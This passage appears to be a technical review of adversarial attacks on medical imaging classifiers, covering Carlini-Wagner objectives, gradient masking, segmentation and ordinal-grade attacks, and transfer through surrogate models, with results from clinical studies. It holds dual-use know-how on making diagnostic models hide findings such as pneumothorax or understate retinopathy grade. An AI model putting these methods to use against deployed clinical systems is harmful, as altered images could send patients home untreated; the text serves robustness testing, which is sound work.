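Carlini and Wagner designed the attack partly to test defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues had proposed as a general defence. To apply this defence, an engineer first trains a network whose softmax divides every logit by a "temperature" T, such as 100. The engineer then trains a second network with the same architecture, using the first network's output probabilities as labels and again setting T = 100. When the second network is used, T is set to 1. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

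Because the logits are divided by 100 during training, the network has to make them about 100 times larger than usual to give confident answers. They stay that large when the division stops. Carlini and Wagner found that the logits' absolute values summed to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

Multiplying all the logits in the linear example by 100 shows why this stops an attack. The gap grows from 2 to 200, and the length of its gradient from 5 to 500. The probability of "benign" is now about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores it as zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also becomes zero, and an attack that relies on it cannot change the image. But the nearest image that the model classifies as benign is still only 200/500 = 0.4 away. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the gradient of the logit gap, which has length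 500, and finds that image once c reaches 0.0016.

This is gradient masking, in which the defence hides useful gradients from an attack but does not remove the adversarial examples. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image, under all three norms, against distilled networks for handwritten digits and small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset). With random targets, distillation raised the mean L2 norm of the perturbations from 1.76 to 2.2 on the digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on the photographs. Carlini and Wagner call this "slightly worse" for the attack, which understates the near doubling on the photographs. They also trained networks on the digits at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no correlation between temperature and perturbation size.

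*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), a short companion paper by Carlini and Wagner, repaired an earlier L0 attack that distillation had stopped. It divided the logits by T before the softmax and made two other small changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits against a distilled network, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The original attack already used logits, so it had failed for a different reason. It gave equal weight to every logit, including those of classes with no chance of being predicted, and distillation magnified this flaw. The function f avoids this flaw by using only the logits of the target class and the highest-scoring other class.

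When Carlini and Wagner applied the same division to FGSM, distillation still stopped the attack, and they could not explain why. An attack can therefore still fail after a tester has fixed the problem of zero gradients.

### One score or many findings

The attack's objective assumes that exactly one class wins. Many clinical models instead have a single logit, s, which a sigmoid function turns into the probability of disease, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With no rival class, the threshold for raising a flag takes its place. If the product raises a flag at probability q, an attack that hides the disease can use

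$$f(x')=\max\Big(s(x')-\ln\frac{q}{1-q},\,-\kappa\Big)$$

For a false alarm, the two terms of the difference change places. Suppose a model gives pneumothorax a probability of 73%, which corresponds to a logit of 1. To hide the finding at a threshold of 50%, an attack must lower the logit by 1.0. A screening product might use a threshold of 20% to miss fewer cases, and the logit must then fall by 2.4. A tester who assumes 50% would count images as successes that the product still flags. Taking s before the sigmoid also matters, because in 32-bit arithmetic a logit above about 17 gives a probability of exactly 1, and a gradient computed from that probability can be zero even in a model with no added defence.

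A chest X-ray model may report many findings at once, each with its own threshold. If the pneumothorax score drops from first place to second but stays above its threshold, a test that looks only at the top finding records a success although the flag is still there. Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, adapt the Carlini-Wagner attack by dividing the labels into a set A to change, a set B to keep and a remainder that may do anything. In logits, their objective becomes

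$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\Big[\sum_{a\in A}\max(y_a s_a+\kappa,0)+\sum_{b\in B}\max(\kappa-y_b s_b,0)\Big]$$

Here s is the logit of a finding measured from its own threshold, and y is +1 if the finding is present and −1 if it is absent. Suppose pneumothorax has a score of +2 and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) has a score of +1.5, and the tester wants to hide only the pneumothorax, with κ = 0. The penalty starts at 2. If a perturbation lowers the two scores to −0.1 and −0.5, the pneumothorax term is zero, but the search continues because the effusion is now hidden too, which adds 0.5. When no perturbation meets every condition, Song and colleagues keep the one that meets the most. Clinical testers should report these partial results separately, because the perturbation may have failed to hide the pneumothorax.

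The choice of labels can also reflect clinical risk. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, steered PGD towards findings that rarely occur with the model's top finding. For a model trained on ChestX-ray14, the top finding stayed correct in 13.8% of images under an ordinary untargeted attack and in 2.7% under the steered one. However, rarity is an imperfect measure of harm, because a missed pneumothorax is dangerous whatever finding replaces it. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) studies attacks that make the classifier output as many labels as possible, which would cause many false alarms in a hospital.

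### Ordered grades

Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 (none) to 4 (proliferative). An untargeted attack treats a change from 3 to 4 the same as a change from 3 to 0, but only the second could send a patient home untreated. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Ordinal Deep Learning for cross-Dataset Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (2026), most existing methods treat the grades as unordered classes. For such a model, a tester can ask for any grade up to k by comparing the highest logit above k with the highest logit at or below it:

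$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i>k}Z_i(x')-\max_{i\le k}Z_i(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

Other models compute a single severity score and compare it with ordered thresholds, so the attack has to push the score below a particular threshold. With thresholds at −1, 0.5, 2 and 3.5, an eye with a score of 2.6 has grade 3. The score must drop by 0.6 to reach grade 2, by 2.1 to reach grade 1 and by 3.6 to reach grade 0. If the model is linear and the gradient of the score has length 5, the required perturbations are 0.12, 0.42 and 0.72. Screening programmes commonly refer patients from grade 2 upwards, so the most important figure is 0.42, the perturbation that lowers the eye to grade 1. An untargeted attack would give 0.12.

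*Look at What Matters* (2026) proposes a model of this type whose grade depends only on how strongly the image matches fourteen learned lesion patterns. An attack can change the grade only by changing one or more of these fourteen match strengths, so a tester can see which ones it changed.

### Segmentation masks

A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as tumour or background, so the attack has one condition per pixel. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, point out that a street photograph of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has more than two million conditions, and that Carlini and Wagner's search for a single c cannot handle them, because a value large enough for the pixel that is hardest to change is far too large for the others. Their attack gives each pixel its own weight and adjusts it during the search. On one set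 of street photographs, it caused every model they tested to mislabel at least 99% of pixels, using perturbations with an average L-infinity norm below one grey level.

A mask in which nearly every pixel is wrong would look absurd to a radiologist, so Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, use a plausible target mask from another patient's image. Their attack uses the gradient from only those pixels that do not yet match the target. Over 1,000 attacks on a model that outlines the optic disc, the overlap with the target mask (the shared area divided by the combined area) averaged 97%, with a mean L2 norm of 2.47 on the 0-to-1 scale. When all pixels contributed to the gradient throughout, the overlap was 47% and the norm 4.60. These perturbations are not minimal. The largest change to a single pixel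 averaged 0.17, or 43 grey levels, and Rony and colleagues attribute the perturbations' size to the fixed weight between distance and error.

The measure of success also needs to change. A 30-pixel nodule fills 0.06% of a 224 by 224 image, so a model that misses it entirely can still label 99.94% of pixels correctly. Medical studies therefore often use the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes, and is zero when the model misses the nodule entirely.

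### Deeper pixels and whole volumes

*Practical Window Setting Optimization for Medical Image Deep Learning* (2018) reports that images in DICOM, the standard medical format, usually have 12 or 16 bits per pixel, or 4,096 or 65,536 levels. Finer levels preserve smaller perturbations. In the linear example, the change of 0.0018 per pixel that rounded to zero at 8 bits is 7.3 levels at 12 bits. Rounding it to 7 leaves malignant ahead by only 0.09 logits. Setting κ to 0.14 would offset the worst possible rounding error at 12 bits, whereas 8 bits would require 2.2.

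The tester has to round the perturbed pixel values to the intensity levels that exist at the point of attack. Public datasets can have fewer levels than the original images. *WindowNet* (2023) notes that the MIMIC chest X-rays have 12 bits, while ChestX-ray14 was already reduced to 8 bits when it was released. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) converted 16-bit X-rays to 8 bits before adding test noise, which made three datasets comparable. To test an attack on the archived 16-bit file, the tester should convert the image to 8 bits after adding the perturbation, because the hospital converts it at that point.

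Windowing then becomes part of the function that the attack differentiates. The tanh formula can cover any range of stored values, from L to U, as L + ½(U − L)(tanh(w) + 1). However, the window has zero slope outside its limits. A CT pixel 10 Hounsfield units below the window could affect the model if it rose by 11, but its gradient is zero, so the search can miss some perturbations that an attacker could use.

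CT and MRI scans are volumes, and their size alone raises the L2 norm of a perturbation. A block of 96 by 96 by 96 voxels has 884,736 values, so changing each by 0.02 gives an L2 norm of 18.8, against 4.5 for the 224 by 224 image. Each step also takes much more computation. Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, used blocks of this size and attacks that lower the Dice score directly, with 20 steps for the iterative pixel-based ones. They did not include Carlini-Wagner. Their "attack success rate" is the average fall in the Dice score, not a share of images.

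One attack changes the volume's frequency components instead of individual voxels. *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* (2023) introduced this attack and reported a higher success rate than voxel-based attacks for a similar visible change. Malik and colleagues confirmed the advantage only in part. On abdominal CT scans from the BTCV dataset, the frequency attack lowered the Dice score by an average of 56 points out of 100, and PGD lowered it by 41. On heart MRI, PGD lowered the score by 62 points and the frequency attack by 33.

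## What does the attack do to clinical models when everything is known?

A tester who has the weights of an undefended clinical classifier can often make almost all of its answers wrong by changing each pixel by about one grey level. Finlayson and colleagues reported early results of this kind in 2018, using PGD and visible patches rather than the Carlini-Wagner attack. *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) compared ten attacks on two chest X-ray networks. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) tested a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on three kinds of medical image.

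### Three diagnoses and four attacks

Ma and colleagues trained one classifier for each of three decisions: whether a retinal photograph shows diabetic retinopathy that needs a referral, whether a chest X-ray shows pneumothorax or no finding, and whether a skin lesion is malignant or benign. Each was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with new final layers and an input of 224 by 224 pixels. They ran four untargeted attacks with full access to the classifiers: FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. BIM took 40 steps, while PGD and Carlini-Wagner took 20 each.

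Their Carlini-Wagner attack keeps the logit gap from the previous section's L2 search as its objective, but uses PGD to lower it inside a fixed L-infinity budget. This gives a success rate at each budget, not the smallest perturbation for each image. Papers call both versions "CW", so a reader has to check the methods section to see which one the researchers ran.

The table gives the percentage of images that each model still classified correctly.

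| Attack | Retina, ε = 1/255 | Skin, ε = 1/255 | Chest X-ray, ε = 1/255 | Chest X-ray, ε = 0.3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 87.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| FGSM | 1.2 | 30.0 | 1.9 | 16.3 |
| BIM | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| PGD | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The chest X-ray model performed poorly even on unaltered images. Its AUC was 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so its 94% accuracy probably reflects a test set in which most X-rays show no finding.

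Ma and colleagues scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, so if the budget applies to that scale, 1/255 is half a grey level. Whether or not it does, 0.3/255 is less than half a grey level, and saving the altered image as an 8-bit file would restore the original. The last column therefore describes an attacker who can change the pixel values after the software has loaded the file, or one who alters a file with more bits per pixel.

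Ma and colleagues also trained chest X-ray models with three and four classes, by adding "mass" and then "nodule". At 0.3/255, accuracy under FGSM fell from 16.3% with two classes to 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. They concluded that models with more classes are more vulnerable. Accuracy under Carlini-Wagner was 0.5%, 1.8% and 0.2%, which does not follow this pattern, but these figures are so close to zero that they can hardly support a ranking.

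The same study found that these adversarial examples were easy to detect. One detector measures how densely training images of the predicted class surround the new image in logit space. Its AUC for separating altered images from clean ones was above 99% for every attack and dataset. A detector trained only on FGSM examples recognised the other three attacks perfectly. Ma and colleagues suggest that the perturbations disturb the network's features far outside the lesion, which makes them stand out against the simple features of a normal medical image. However, the skin test set had only 107 images, and the attacks, unlike later ones, were not designed to avoid a detector.

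### Other clinical studies with the Carlini-Wagner attack

Few medical studies have used the attack. Ghamizi and colleagues surveyed 16 peer-reviewed studies of chest X-ray classifiers from 2018 to 2021 and listed the attack for four of them. One was the study by Ma and colleagues. Tian and colleagues tested pneumonia models (ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet), while Xue and colleagues and Tripathi and colleagues tested three-class models (ResNet-18 and VGG-16). The survey's table doesn't include the norm or the settings, so the last three studies may have used either version of the attack. Ghamizi and colleagues add that most of the 16 studies ran potentially strong attacks with very few steps and a limited budget.

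Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) did run the L2 search in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*. They tested a program that stands in for human readers when physicists choose the radiation dose of a CT protocol. Its input is a CT image of a plastic phantom, which may contain a cylindrical insert 3 to 7 mm wide. A U-Net, a network that condenses an image and then rebuilds a map of the same size, returns a confidence score from 0 to 3 and the insert's position. They trained five copies of the model, each on a different four-fifths of 30,000 images. With full access to the model, no target class and κ = 0.01, the attack changed the score on 52% of images and the position on 55%.

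These rates are surprisingly low given that the L2 attack can change an image as much as it needs to. On the same scoring task, single-step FGSM reached about 75% at its best perturbation budget, so adversarial examples exist for at least that share of images, and the Carlini-Wagner search missed many of them. One possible reason is that the model computes a single continuous score, which Balli and colleagues converted into four artificial logits for the attack. When they raised κ above about 0.5, the success rate dropped sharply because the attack could not push the artificial logits that far apart. An attack that pushed the score itself past the nearest threshold would avoid this limit.

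Balli and colleagues describe the Carlini-Wagner perturbations as less perceptible than those from FGSM, but they report neither their L2 norms nor the number of search steps. The 52% is a lower bound on how often the model can fail, and it doesn't show how small a perturbation can cause a failure.

Other recent studies have used fixed budgets instead. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) attacks the image encoder of LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images, with L-infinity budgets of 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. The attack uses the Adam optimiser, as Carlini and Wagner did, but sharing an optimiser does not make it a Carlini-Wagner attack.

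### Are medical models easier to attack?

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical models are easier to attack than models for everyday photographs, because attacks on the medical models generally succeeded with perturbations smaller than 1/255, while attacks on the photograph models often needed more than 8/255. Papers such as *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) still repeat this claim.

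This comparison is unfair because the figure for photographs comes from another paper's targeted attacks, which had to reach one particular class out of many, while the medical attacks were untargeted and only had to cross one boundary. The choice of attack also matters. Carlini and Wagner's own L-infinity attack on ImageNet needed an average change of about 1/255 when untargeted and 1.5/255 when given a random target class. These figures are not strictly comparable with Ma's either, since an average is lower than the budget needed to fool 99% of images, but they suggest that much of the eightfold gap came from how the attacks were run.

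Ma and colleagues also plotted the loss around a few images and found that it rose much more steeply around the medical ones than around the others. A steep loss can mean that the decision boundary is close, but it can also result from large logits, such as those a network produces after defensive distillation.

They proposed two causes. The first is texture. Maps of the pixels that most affect the output covered larger areas in some medical images, which gives an attack more influential pixels to change. They concede that photographs can have complex textures too. Balli and colleagues provide some indirect support. In their phantom images, successful Carlini-Wagner attacks on the score shifted one texture measure by about 20%, while the overall brightness statistics hardly changed. This shows that the model was sensitive to texture, but it doesn't show that medical models are more sensitive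 than others.

Finlayson and colleagues point to a third explanation, standard positioning and exposure, which matters most for an attack at the scanner. This standardization does not explain why a smaller perturbation would be enough when the tester changes the model's input directly.

*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) offers a more general account, based on "label sharpness". A dataset has sharp labels if very similar images can belong to different classes. An X-ray with a small pneumothorax may differ from a normal one only along the edge of a lung, whereas a cat and a truck differ almost everywhere. With sharp labels, the model's decision boundary has to pass close to many of the images. In tests on medical datasets and on pairs of classes from ordinary datasets, FGSM raised the loss more where the labels were sharper, and medical datasets typically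 had sharper labels. Using pairs of classes removes one flaw in Ma's comparison, but the study relied on a single-step attack. If this account is right, vulnerability depends on the diagnosis, and a subtle finding should be easier to hide than an obvious one.

### The evidence on model size

The other cause that Ma and colleagues proposed, which they considered the most important, is that developers use networks designed for a thousand classes of photograph on much simpler medical tasks. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, tested this idea with FGSM and PGD. They trained a plain five-layer network and ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on chest X-rays, skin images and cross-sectional scans of the retina (OCT). All five had similar accuracy on clean images. Under PGD with a budget of 1, apparently one grey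 level, accuracy on chest X-rays was 88% for the five-layer network, 15% for the ResNet-8 and less than 1% for the ResNet-50. Rodriguez and colleagues advise developers who cannot defend a model to choose the smallest one that performs adequately.

The results do not quite support that advice. Among the ResNets, size made little consistent difference beyond 20 layers: on skin images, the three larger ones kept 38%, 42% and 44%, in order of increasing depth. The five-layer network stands apart, but it is shallow rather than small. Its filters are 7 by 7 pixels and their number doubles from 32 to 512, which gives it about 8.5 million weights, and an eight-layer ResNet would normally have fewer. It also lacks the ResNets' skip connections, so any of these differences could explain its resistance. And since both attacks computed their loss from probabilities, gradient masking is another possibility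 that a Carlini-Wagner attack on the logits could have tested. (After adversarial training, the order reversed on the OCT scans, where the ResNet-50 did best.)

Other studies found that compact networks did worse. In *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018), attacks lowered the accuracy of MobileNet, a compact network, by 25% on skin lesions, compared with 7% and 17% for two much deeper Inception networks. Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, added watermarks to X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and MobileNetV2 lost accuracy more easily than two larger DenseNets. They suspect this is because it has fewer parameters. Neither study ran the Carlini-Wagner attack or gave the attack access to the model under test, so they are weak evidence about attacks with full access. Together with Rodriguez and colleagues' results, they give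 no good reason to choose a model for its size alone.

### Chest X-rays with many findings

Ghamizi and colleagues object to drawing general conclusions from one dataset, one network and two classes. They attacked DenseNet-121 models that report up to 18 findings, using PGD with 25 steps and a budget of 1/255. The models differed only in their training data. The table shows how the models performed on attacked ChestX-ray14 images when the attacker had full access. The first measure is how often the most probable finding was correct, and the second is the average share of the three most probable findings that matched the reference labels.

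| Training data | Top finding correct | Overlap in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.8% | 21.4% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| All three | 4.8% | 32.1% |

Which model ranks first depends on both the measure and the test images. The ChestX-ray14 model kept the correct top finding in 34.4% of attacked CheXpert images but only 3.3% of attacked PadChest images. When both were trained on the combined data, a DenseNet-121 beat a ResNet-50 on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert images but lost to it on PadChest images.

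The reference labels are another difficulty, since radiologists disagree and CheXpert marks some findings as "uncertain". If a perturbation changes the output from one defensible reading to another, it is unclear whether the attack has succeeded. Success is also hard to judge when findings often occur together, such as infiltration and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), because mistaking one for the other may do less harm than other errors.

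Ghamizi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that some models resist attack and that earlier claims of 100% success are "far from true". They give no matching figures for unaltered images, so a reader cannot tell how much accuracy the attack removed. Their PGD attack also seems to have missed adversarial examples. When they raised the budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255, the share of images with a correct top finding rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a competent attack cannot do worse with it. They themselves suggest that 25 steps may have been too few. Their warning about rankings is still justified, because the order of the models changed with the dataset and the measure.

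### Smallest perturbations instead of success rates

Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) show in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* that a success rate near 100% reveals little about how undefended models differ. They tested five networks on 660 skin images at a budget of 4/255, using FGSM, PGD and two attacks from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks that mostly sets its own step sizes. They did not use Carlini-Wagner.

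| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack (two attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.9% | 65.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.6% | 47.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% | 55.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% | 56.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.7% | 61.7% | 15.2% | 12.7% |

DenseNet-121 beats the three networks at zero by two images. The networks differ more under FGSM, but ResNet-50, which does best there, falls to zero under the stronger attacks. Only ConvNeXt, a newer design that borrows ideas from transformers, stands out under all the strong attacks, and that result comes from a single training run.

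A lower budget might separate the other four, but the tester would have to guess which one. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack avoids the guess by measuring a distance dᵢ for each image i, the size of the smallest perturbation it found. For N images, the success rate at any budget ε is then

$$S(\epsilon)=\frac{\text{number of images with } d_i\le\epsilon}{N}$$

Suppose the attack finds L2 distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for five images on model A, and 0.1, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 for the same images on model B.

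| L2 budget | Success on model A | Success on model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 100% |

The models would look equal in a test at 1.5, and A would look better in a test at 0.15. The full list shows that B is usually harder to fool, with a median distance of 1.0 against 0.4 for A, except on one very fragile image. In a clinical test, the next step would be to examine that image, for example to see whether it shows a disease that the model can easily miss.

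If the search has no limit on distance, a tester should also expect a 100% success rate, since enough change can turn any X-ray into one from the other class. A lower rate, like the 52% that Balli and colleagues report, mainly suggests that the search was too weak. For the same reason, comparing attacks by success rate alone can mislead. *Tailoring adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for targeted class manipulation*, which uses everyday photographs, lists both Carlini-Wagner and a targeted form of FGSM at 100%, although the FGSM variant distorted the images heavily.

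The distances are only upper limits and depend on the norm, and some newer attacks no longer aim for a small perturbation. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) examines whether an altered image can fool a classifier and still be a plausible X-ray. A tester using such an attack needs a radiologist to confirm that the correct diagnosis has not changed, in addition to measuring the distance.

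## Does the attack still work when the model's weights are unknown?

The attack can still work, but Carlini-Wagner is designed to find the smallest perturbation, which is the kind least likely to succeed when the weights are unknown. Without the weights, a tester attacks a surrogate model, either downloaded or trained for the same task, and then gives the altered image to the target. The attack has transferred if the target also gets the image wrong. Transfer depends mainly on how closely the surrogate resembles the target and how far the attack pushes the image past the surrogate's decision boundary.

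### Why the smallest perturbation transfers poorly

In the earlier linear example, "malignant" leads by 2 logits and the gradient of that gap has length 5. Suppose the target and the surrogate both have these values, but their gradients point in different directions, with a cosine of 0.4 between them. A step of length d against the surrogate's gradient lowers the surrogate's gap by 5d but the target's by only 2d (0.4 × 5d).

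With κ = 0, the attack stops at d = 0.4, on the surrogate's boundary. The target's gap has fallen only from 2 to 1.2, so the target still outputs "malignant". The target's boundary is at d = 1.0, where the attack stops when κ = 3. The tester therefore needs a κ above 3, which makes the perturbation at least 2.5 times as long as with κ = 0.

More generally, if g is the gap and L the length of its gradient, with subscripts for target and surrogate, the conditions are

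$$d>\frac{g_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}\cos\theta},\qquad \kappa> L_{\text{surrogate}}\,\frac{g_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}\cos\theta}-g_{\text{surrogate}}$$

The table gives the values at which the image just reaches the target's boundary.

| Cosine between the gradients | Length of step | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 18 |

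A cosine of 0.4 is already high. Two unrelated directions in an image of 224 by 224 pixels typically have a cosine of about 1/224, which would require a step of about 90. In a deep network the gradients also change along the step, so the table shows a pattern but can't be used to predict a particular case. Since the tester knows neither the cosine nor the target's gap, the practical course is to try several values of κ and report the perturbation size and transfer rate for each.

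Carlini and Wagner ran this kind of test on handwritten digits. They trained two networks, each on half of the training data, then attacked one and tested the resulting images on the other. The share that also fooled the other network rose linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation, they needed κ = 40 to reach 100%. Because the attack never uses the target's gradients, a defence that only hides them offers no protection. Carlini and Wagner recommend checking any new defence by making high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model and showing that they fail on the defended one.

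Because κ is measured in the surrogate's logits, a κ of 20 is not a setting to copy to other models. If all the surrogate's logits in the linear example were 100 times larger, κ = 3 would give a step of 0.406, barely above the minimum, and a step of 1.0 would require κ = 300.

### Rankings against FGSM and PGD

FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget, however close the surrogate's boundary is. With ε = 0.02, it changes a 224 by 224 image by an L2 distance of 4.5, about eleven times the minimal step in the linear example. If all the surrogate's slopes have the same size, this change is enough to cross the target's boundary whenever the cosine is above 0.09. A ranking of FGSM against a minimal Carlini-Wagner attack therefore partly reflects the difference in perturbation size.

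The largest such comparison, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), tested nine attacks on commercial services that recognise everyday photographs. The researchers sent altered images to services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu without knowing their architectures, weights or training data. On an object-recognition task, averaged over all settings, the services misclassified between 6% and 23% of the altered images. Relative to a common baseline attack, FGSM raised the rate by 7.3 percentage points and PGD by 0.3, while Carlini-Wagner lowered it by 4.7. FGSM also did best on gender recognition. Mao and colleagues note that an earlier laboratory comparison by Su and colleagues ranked the three attacks in the same order.

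The size of the perturbation explains much of this. In the object task, its L2 norm correlated above 0.8 with the misclassification rate, while its L-infinity norm correlated at most 0.41. To test the idea, the researchers drew random patterns of +0.1 and −0.1 until one fooled the surrogate. Although these patterns used no gradient, the Google service misclassified 39% of the resulting images and the Amazon service 17%. However, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the patterns change every value by about 25 grey levels, so ordinary image damage may have caused many of the errors.

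Mao and colleagues also question κ as a predictor of transfer. On the Alibaba and Amazon services, images with a larger logit gap on the surrogate were no more likely to transfer. The gap between the two highest probabilities predicted success better. These results are compatible with the digit experiment, because Mao and colleagues pooled images from many attacks and surrogates whose logits have different scales, while Carlini and Wagner changed only κ. However, the probability gap saturates. With two classes it is 0.905 at κ = 3, 0.9993 at κ = 8 and indistinguishable from 1 at κ = 18, although the last two correspond to steps of 2.0 and 4.0 in the table.

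### Three clinical tasks with surrogates

Bortsova and colleagues carried out the most informative clinical experiments on transfer. They used FGSM and PGD, not Carlini-Wagner, on three tasks: screening retinal photographs (fundus images) for diabetic retinopathy that needs referral, labelling 14 findings on chest X-rays, and detecting breast cancer metastases in microscope images of lymph nodes. The attacker could not query the target model and never had its weights. Depending on the test, the attacker's surrogate model could share the target's architecture (Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121), its training images, its ImageNet pretraining, or none of these. Bortsova and colleagues call all of these attacks black-box, but many are grey-box in the sense that the attacker lacks only the weights.

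The paper's first authors tried six perturbation budgets and chose ε = 0.02 by eye, as the largest change that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image. Their pixel scale runs from −1 to 1, so this is about 2.5 grey levels, half of what the same number means on a 0-to-1 scale. The change was faintly visible on X-rays and almost invisible on the other two kinds of image.

To rule out ordinary image damage, they randomly shuffled each perturbation's values among the pixels. The shuffled version has the same size but no longer points in a harmful direction. On fundus images, the AUC of randomly initialised models was 0.86 with no perturbation, 0.85 with shuffled FGSM noise and 0.44 with the real perturbation. For X-rays and lymph nodes, the shuffled noise made no measurable difference at this budget. At three times the budget, shuffled FGSM noise lowered the fundus AUC to 0.73, so some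 of the attack's effect there was ordinary image damage. Mao and colleagues' random patterns would be easier to interpret with a similar control.

The main results are below, as AUCs averaged over FGSM and PGD and over the two target architectures.

| Target and surrogate | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pretrained on ImageNet** | | | |
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
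| Same architecture, same data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different architecture, same data | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Both trained from random weights** | | | |
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, separate data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same architecture, separate data, half as much | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different architecture, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
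| Different architecture, separate data, half as much | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

An AUC of 0.00 means that practically every diseased eye scores below every healthy one. Wherever the manufacturer sets the threshold, the model either misses almost all the diseased eyes or flags almost all the healthy ones. This figure applies when the attacker knows the correct labels and alters every image. Altering a single patient's image would not reverse the overall ranking, but the result suggests that it would probably move that image's score a long way in the wrong direction.

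Pretraining made the fundus models highly vulnerable only when the target and surrogate had the same starting point. When only the target was pretrained and the surrogate had the same architecture, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.80, not to 0.00. A tester who attacks a pretrained product through a surrogate trained from scratch could therefore wrongly conclude that the product is fairly safe. The cloud results are consistent with this explanation. Pretraining the surrogate slightly lowered misclassification for objects and slightly raised it for gender, and nobody outside the cloud companies knows how their models were initialised.

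Bortsova and colleagues offer two explanations for why pretraining helps attacks transfer between networks. Two pretrained networks with the same architecture start from identical weights, which may lead them to learn similar features. Both networks may also retain features learned from ImageNet photographs. The first explanation can't fully explain this, since pretraining also helped attacks between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, which have no weights in common.

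The effect of pretraining reversed in the lymph-node task. With the same architecture, the attack lowered the AUC to 0.41 between randomly initialised models but only to 0.61 between pretrained ones. Pretraining had not improved accuracy on this task, whereas it had helped a little on chest X-rays and most on fundus images. Bortsova and colleagues therefore suggest that transfer increases with the benefit from pretraining, because a model that benefits more retains more of what it learned from ImageNet. That is plausible, but three tasks are very few for a correlation, and the reversal disappeared when they trained the lymph-node target models on a tenth of the data.

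### Private training data

Those smaller targets most resemble a product that a company has trained on its own small dataset. Bortsova and colleagues trained them on about 4,000 fundus images, 4,000 X-rays or 15,000 lymph-node patches, and trained the surrogates on roughly ten times as many images from other patients. The attacker therefore lacks both the weights and the training data.

| Target and surrogate | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
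|---|---|---|---|
| Both pretrained, no attack | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Both pretrained, different architecture | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Both from random weights, no attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Both from random weights, same architecture | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

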